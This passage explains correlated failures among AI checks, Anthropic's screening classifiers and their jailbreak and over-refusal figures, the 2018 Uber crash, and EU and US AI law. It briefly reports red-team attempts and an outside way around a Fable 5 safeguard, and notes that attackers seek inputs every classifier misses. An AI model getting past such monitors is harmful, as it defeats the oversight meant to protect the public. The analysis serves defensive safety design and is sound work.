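Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would provide.

Checks can fail together more often than expected even when the correlation between every pair is low. Suppose check A fails when one coin lands tails, check B fails when another does, and check C fails when the two coins match. Each pair of checks is independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found something similar in 67 models. They all failed together on 5.2% of maths problems, while a calculation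 from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it represents only 17 problems. A developer who wants to rely on several models should therefore count how often they all fail on the same test item.

### Classifiers that screen a language model

A screening classifier is a smaller model that reads users' messages to a language model, its replies, or both, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for two generations of classifiers that screen in particular for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

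| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get past the safeguards | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without the classifiers | Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The success figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much safer the second generation is. The drop in wrongful refusals matters for a large service. With ten million harmless requests a day, it would wrongly refuse about 5,000 at the newer rate, compared with 38,000 extra refusals at the older one.

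Two classifiers can reduce either missed dangers or wrongful refusals, depending on how the developer connects them. Suppose each one misses 5% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, independently of the other.

| Rule | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use one classifier | 5% | 2% |
| Block if either one flags the request | 0.25% | 4% |
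| Block only if both flag it | 10% | 0.04% |

Anthropic's second generation is closest to the last rule. A probe that uses little compute checks every exchange by reading the guarded model's internal activity, and only the exchanges it flags go to a second check that uses more compute. The developer can make the probe very sensitive so that it misses little. If it missed 1% of dangerous requests and flagged 10% of harmless ones, the two checks together would miss about 6% of dangerous requests and wrongly block 0.2% of harmless ones. The second check would run on only about a tenth of the harmless traffic.

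The second check combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Anthropic found that the two detect different things, so their errors are at least partly independent. This may not be true of probes in general. When Gorbett and colleagues compared probes on different models with the models' written answers, the probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated.

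A developer can also catch more dangerous requests by accepting that the system will refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers designed to block even many requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), outside researchers soon found a way around one of the safeguards. The company trained a new classifier that blocked this method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding work.

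Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced these blocks by about 85%. The blocks could hinder users with legitimate questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they cut Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answered it. This resembles the simplex architecture, except that the backup model had not been proven safe. It was safer mainly because it was less able to help a malicious user.

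Anthropic acknowledges that these classifiers can fail. Someone trying to get past several safeguards will look for a request that all of them miss, so multiplying their average miss rates overstates the system's safety. A safeguard that uses different information should be harder to defeat in the same way. For example, Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns, which can reveal misuse that no single request would.

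### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object or a bicycle, and kept switching. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it didn't recognize that she was crossing the car's path. The tracker in the stop-sign simulations had kept this kind of position history through the missed frames.

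Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. Uber's software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. After that second, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

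The only remaining monitor was the operator in the driver's seat. Uber had used two people in each test car until a few months earlier. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The investigators called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine that usually works.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on during tests and removed the one-second delay. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, and put a second person back in the car.

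## How laws sort AI systems by capability, use and place in a product

Lawmakers have to decide which AI systems need strict rules before most of those systems exist. They mostly sort systems by capability, use and place in a product. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses all three tests.

| Test | What decides the result | Where the AI Act uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
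| Capability | What a model can do, often estimated from the computing that went into training it | Rules for general-purpose models | A large language model that nobody has built a product on yet |
| Purpose | The use that the provider describes | List of high-risk uses | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Failure | The harm that could follow if the component went wrong | Rules for safety components | Software that adjusts a gas burner |

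Under the Act, a provider is whoever puts a model or system on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

### What a model can do

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the Act sorts AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

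The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a language model, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold of 10^25. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.

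Providers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can designate a model below the threshold. According to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it can base this decision on the model's autonomy and use of tools. The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it has an interface, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems can both apply to it.

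Many providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four jobs that the code requires providers to assign for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

The best argument for a capability test is that regulators can apply it early. The developer of a downloadable model has little control over it after release, so rules that apply only once the model is put to a particular use would come too late to affect the decision to publish it. The number of operations used in training is also fairly easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training ends.

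Computing is a crude measure of capability. Suppose the computing needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. A model with that ability that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years, and later models would have the same ability but fall below the threshold. The threshold also misses specialised biological models that need much less computing. Regulators can partly correct for this by designating individual models, but they first have to find out which ones are dangerous.

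### What a system is for

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two ways a system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Its use can be on the Act's list, or it can be a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

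The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are still a draft. According to the Commission, the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and formal adoption will follow. Even the final version will not bind the courts.

The listed uses fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential private and public services
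- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count. The European Commission's *Employment* names automated job matching and ranking tools, so the hospital's software for ranking nurses would be on the list. The Commission says the benefits category excludes software that only suggests which official should assess an application for benefits, because it does not evaluate the application.

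The kind of model matters less here, but it can affect whether the Act applies. The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, so the hospital's hand-written rule list would probably fall outside it, even if the list rejected more qualified nurses than the language model did.

A system's purpose is the use that its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant could therefore avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. To prevent this, the European Commission's draft classifies the assistant as high-risk if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms does not help if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

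Purpose is a sensible basis for rules because the same model can do little harm in one place and a lot in another. It also lets providers work out their duties before they sell anything. But a list of uses has gaps. The listed education uses cover admissions, grading, choosing a level of education and catching students who cheat in tests, but not looking for weapons. A school that connected the weapon classifier to its door locks would therefore probably have no more duties under this part of the Act than the film archive. The Commission can add missing uses to the list once someone notices them.

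### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

A system with a listed use can escape high-risk status if it does not materially influence decisions. The provider makes this assessment itself and must be able to show that the system does at least one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
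4. It prepares for an assessment without carrying out any of it.

"Narrow" means something different here than it does in "narrow classifier". A model that only scores CVs is a narrow classifier, but its scores affect who gets a job. A general-purpose language model that only converts scanned letters into text may be performing a narrow procedural task.

The European Commission gives examples involving school admissions and visa files. Applied to the hospital, they suggest the following results.

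| What the software does | Exempt on its own? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts applications by the job the nurse applied for | Probably | It uses fixed categories and does not judge anyone |
| Flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Probably | It checks whether something is missing, not whether it is good |
| Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" | No | The label is a judgement that can affect the decision |
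| Scores or ranks the nurses | No | It evaluates them |

The system in the last row would also be ineligible because it profiles people, which means it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. No system with a listed use can have the exemption if it does this.

#### Adding a human

If the hospital's vendor requires a recruiter to approve every rejection, the software's classification under the draft does not change, because its purpose is still to select staff. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use it to avoid those requirements. A person's involvement can serve only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

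Unlike the Commission's rule, the medical and military grids can place software in a lighter category when a person makes the decision. The Commission's rule seems better suited to hiring, because reviewers often accept bad advice. But it gives a vendor with excellent human review the same classification as one whose recruiter clicks "approve" 200 times an hour. The difference in review should appear later, when somebody checks whether each system meets the oversight requirement.

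#### Split systems and linked agents

A vendor might also divide the hospital's software into three modules, one that turns CVs into tables, one that counts years of experience and one that ranks the applicants. The first two might be exempt if the vendor sold them separately. But the European Commission proposes to treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. All three modules would then belong to one high-risk system. The same applies to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

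A module can keep its exemption if it is separable and feeds nothing into the assessment. For instance, software that only booked interview rooms would not affect who got an interview.

This rule fits the evidence that harmless components can combine into something harmful. A regulator following the draft would assess Carlsmith's automated chief executive as one system.

It can be difficult to decide where such a system ends. The appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes a human-resources platform made of several linked applications, including a CV screener from an outside vendor. The vendor may not know how the other applications use the screener's results. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an agent's provider should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems rather than its architecture.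 This is probably the more useful starting point, though the inventory would soon be out of date for an agent that chose its own tools. The same paper concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act.

### What a component's failure would cause

The other way an AI system can become high-risk is by being a safety component of a product such as a lift, toy, medical device or gas appliance, or by being such a product itself. This applies only if EU law requires a third-party conformity assessment for the product, which is an outside check that it meets the rules. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on official technical standards instead, and manufacturers keep that option when the product includes AI.

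A component can be a safety component in either of two ways:

- **Safety function:** the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- **Failure:** its failure or malfunction would put people's health and safety or property in danger.

A camera system that stops a robot when somebody comes near has a safety function. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives software that controls lift doors as an example that meets the failure test. The provider may intend the software only to make the lift efficient, but a door that closes at the wrong moment can injure someone. Software that recommends music in a connected toy meets neither the safety-function test nor the failure test.

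The EU rewrote parts of this scheme in July 2026, because lawmakers thought that the old definition could cover too many systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines a safety function by its intended purpose and adds three paragraphs to Article 6. The first two settle which systems count as safety components:

- **Article 6(1a):** a system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
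- **Article 6(1b):** despite that exclusion, a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Two examples from the draft guidelines show how these paragraphs work together. One system adjusts a household gas burner to waste less fuel. The other learns a family's habits and decides when to turn the heating on.

| | Gas-burner optimiser | Heating scheduler |
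|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Saving energy | Saving energy |
| Safety function? | No | No |
| What a failure could cause | Carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire, if the appliance's design allows it | A cold house or a higher bill |
| Safety component? | Yes, if the design allows that failure | No |

Both systems optimise performance, so their purpose does not distinguish them. Article 6(1a) alone would exclude both, but Article 6(1b) brings the optimiser back into scope.

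The European Commission counts the optimiser as a safety component only if the appliance's design allows a failure of the optimiser to become dangerous. Suppose one boiler lets the optimiser set the mixture of gas and air without limits, while another has a conventional controller that keeps the mixture within a safe range and shuts off the gas when anything goes wrong. The same optimiser could be a safety component in the first boiler and not in the second. A manufacturer therefore has a legal reason to add a simple independent safeguard, which would usually make the boiler safer too.

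The new text is less clear about property. The definition of a safety component includes danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. For example, an optimiser might be able to flood a cellar without hurting anyone. One reading is that Article 6(1a) excludes this optimiser and Article 6(1b) does not reverse the exclusion. Another is that Article 6(1a) does not exclude it, because software that can flood a cellar is not limited to "non-safety" aspects. The Commission's draft does not settle the question because it was published before the amendment became law.

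#### Radio equipment and machinery

*When Is a Safety Component of Radio Equipment a High-Risk AI System*, published by Inside Privacy before the amendment, warned that the rules could cover many, if not all, AI safety components in internet-connected radio equipment. The third new paragraph, Article 6(1c), partly addresses this. A product does not meet the second condition if it needs outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

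The amendment also moved machinery into a separate group, to which most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules would cover the factory press that uses a camera to detect hands.

#### Strengths and limits of the failure test

The failure test is the closest of the three to safety engineering because it involves starting with a harm and working back to the component. It is also harder for a provider to avoid, since calling the component an "efficiency feature" does not change what happens when it fails. The European Commission interprets failure broadly to include false alarms, misses, delays, gradual changes in performance and faults caused by unexpected inputs, but the danger must be more than theoretical.

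The test's main limit is that it misses components that contribute to harm while working as specified, like the rental cars' anti-theft devices. It also requires someone to foresee how a mistake could harm a person, which is easier for a gas burner than for a team of AI agents.

### A ban that combines purpose and capability

The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to a provider in either of two situations:

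- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose.

This test is more precise than one based on capability or purpose alone. A general image generator is not illegal just because it could make such pictures, but its provider cannot avoid responsibility by advertising it for a harmless use. But it is unclear which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". The European Union mentions cleaning training data, training models to refuse, adding filters and detecting abuse. It also expects safeguards to keep up with the state of the art, so a provider that changes nothing could comply one year and fall short the next.

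### When the EU rules apply

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

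The hospital's vendor therefore does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published the harmonised standard on quality management and were still working on the others, according to the European Parliament.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. It may be hard to say when a significant change has happened if the software is built on a language model that its developer keeps updating.

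### Responsibility when a component changes hands

Article 25 of the AI Act covers people who take over somebody else's system. A distributor, deployer or other company becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

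Suppose a company sells a tool for summarising documents and clearly limits it to that use. If a hospital turns the tool into a system for ranking nurses, the hospital becomes the provider of the ranking system. This makes sense because the hospital chose the new use, and the software company may not know about it.

However, the hospital may not know enough about the tool to show that its new system complies. The European Union therefore strengthened the original provider's duty to help. The provider must supply adequate technical documents, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A similar list of assumptions would have helped the engineers who reused Ariane 4's guidance software.

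The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious company will probably put this in every contract, which would leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties and no right to that help. A separate rule requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access needed. That rule has no such exception, but it mostly exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. A supplier that has forbidden the new use is also unlikely to sign such an agreement willingly.

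#### Liability after an injury

The AI Act mainly sets duties that providers must meet before any harm occurs, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who must pay after it does. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive covers software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

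An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The person does not have to prove that anybody was careless.

The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the product's maker built in the component or approved its connection. For example, if the gas-burner optimiser makes a boiler defective and somebody breathes in carbon monoxide, that person could claim full compensation from either company, and the two companies would then have to settle their shares.

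The component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product maker's instructions. Suppose the optimiser's documentation lists an independent gas shut-off as a requirement, but the boiler maker leaves it out. The optimiser's maker would have a good argument that the boiler's design was at fault. That argument would be weaker if the optimiser's maker had never documented the requirement.

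Someone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and lost or corrupted data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. So a nurse unfairly rejected by the hospital's software would need to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

### The SCHUFA judgment

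The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score could itself be such a decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data and reasoning behind her score. It described its method in general terms but refused to disclose the weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only gave lenders information and that they made the decisions.

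The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The court was concerned that applicants would have no way to get an explanation of their score if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would not owe them one, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The court closed this gap in protection by considering what the bank did with the score.

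The disadvantage is that SCHUFA's legal position depends on its customers' behaviour, since the same score could be a decision at one bank and background information at another. The judgment does not give a percentage for "strongly". A high refusal rate alone can mislead, because people with low scores often also have low incomes or other debts. Comparing applicants who differ in their scores but are otherwise similar would give better evidence.

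The hospital's software raises the same issue. It picks 200 of 2,000 applicants, and the recruiter reads only those applications. Although a person makes the final choice, the software's 1,800 rejections would probably be automated decisions under the court's reasoning.

### US laws based on computing and on decisions

US states have mostly put the capability test and the purpose test into separate laws. The main ones now look like this.

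| Law | What brings a system or company under it | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer of models above the same threshold | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
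| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Give notice, explain bad outcomes and offer human review | 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions | Give notice, explain the technology and in many cases let people opt out | 1 January 2027 |

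Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's computing threshold but below California's, which is ten times higher. California's revenue test also exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. This reduces the burden on start-ups, but a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large company's.

Colorado has struggled to regulate AI by the type of decision it is used for. In 2024 it passed a broad law on AI used in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. After companies objected to the cost, the state postponed the law, and in May 2026 it replaced it with a narrower one that relies more on notices and explanations. These cost companies less, but they help people mostly after a bad decision. Any of the state AI laws could still change, because a December 2025 executive order told the US Justice Department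 to challenge such laws in court.

Laws that sort AI systems by training compute and laws that sort them by use miss different harms, so a state that wants to address both harms needs both kinds. Training the hospital's logistic regression on 10,000 past applicants might take about 10^8 operations, a billion billion times fewer than the threshold in California's SB 53. Even if the model rejected every nurse with a career gap, SB 53 would not cover it. A law about loans and jobs would not cover a chatbot that helped somebody make a weapon, because no company would be making a decision about a consumer.

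The laws on decisions also differ in how they treat a human reviewer. California's privacy rules do not cover the technology if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer there can therefore keep its ranking software outside these rules by giving a recruiter enough training, time and authority. In the EU, the same recruiter would help the employer comply, but the software would still be high-risk.
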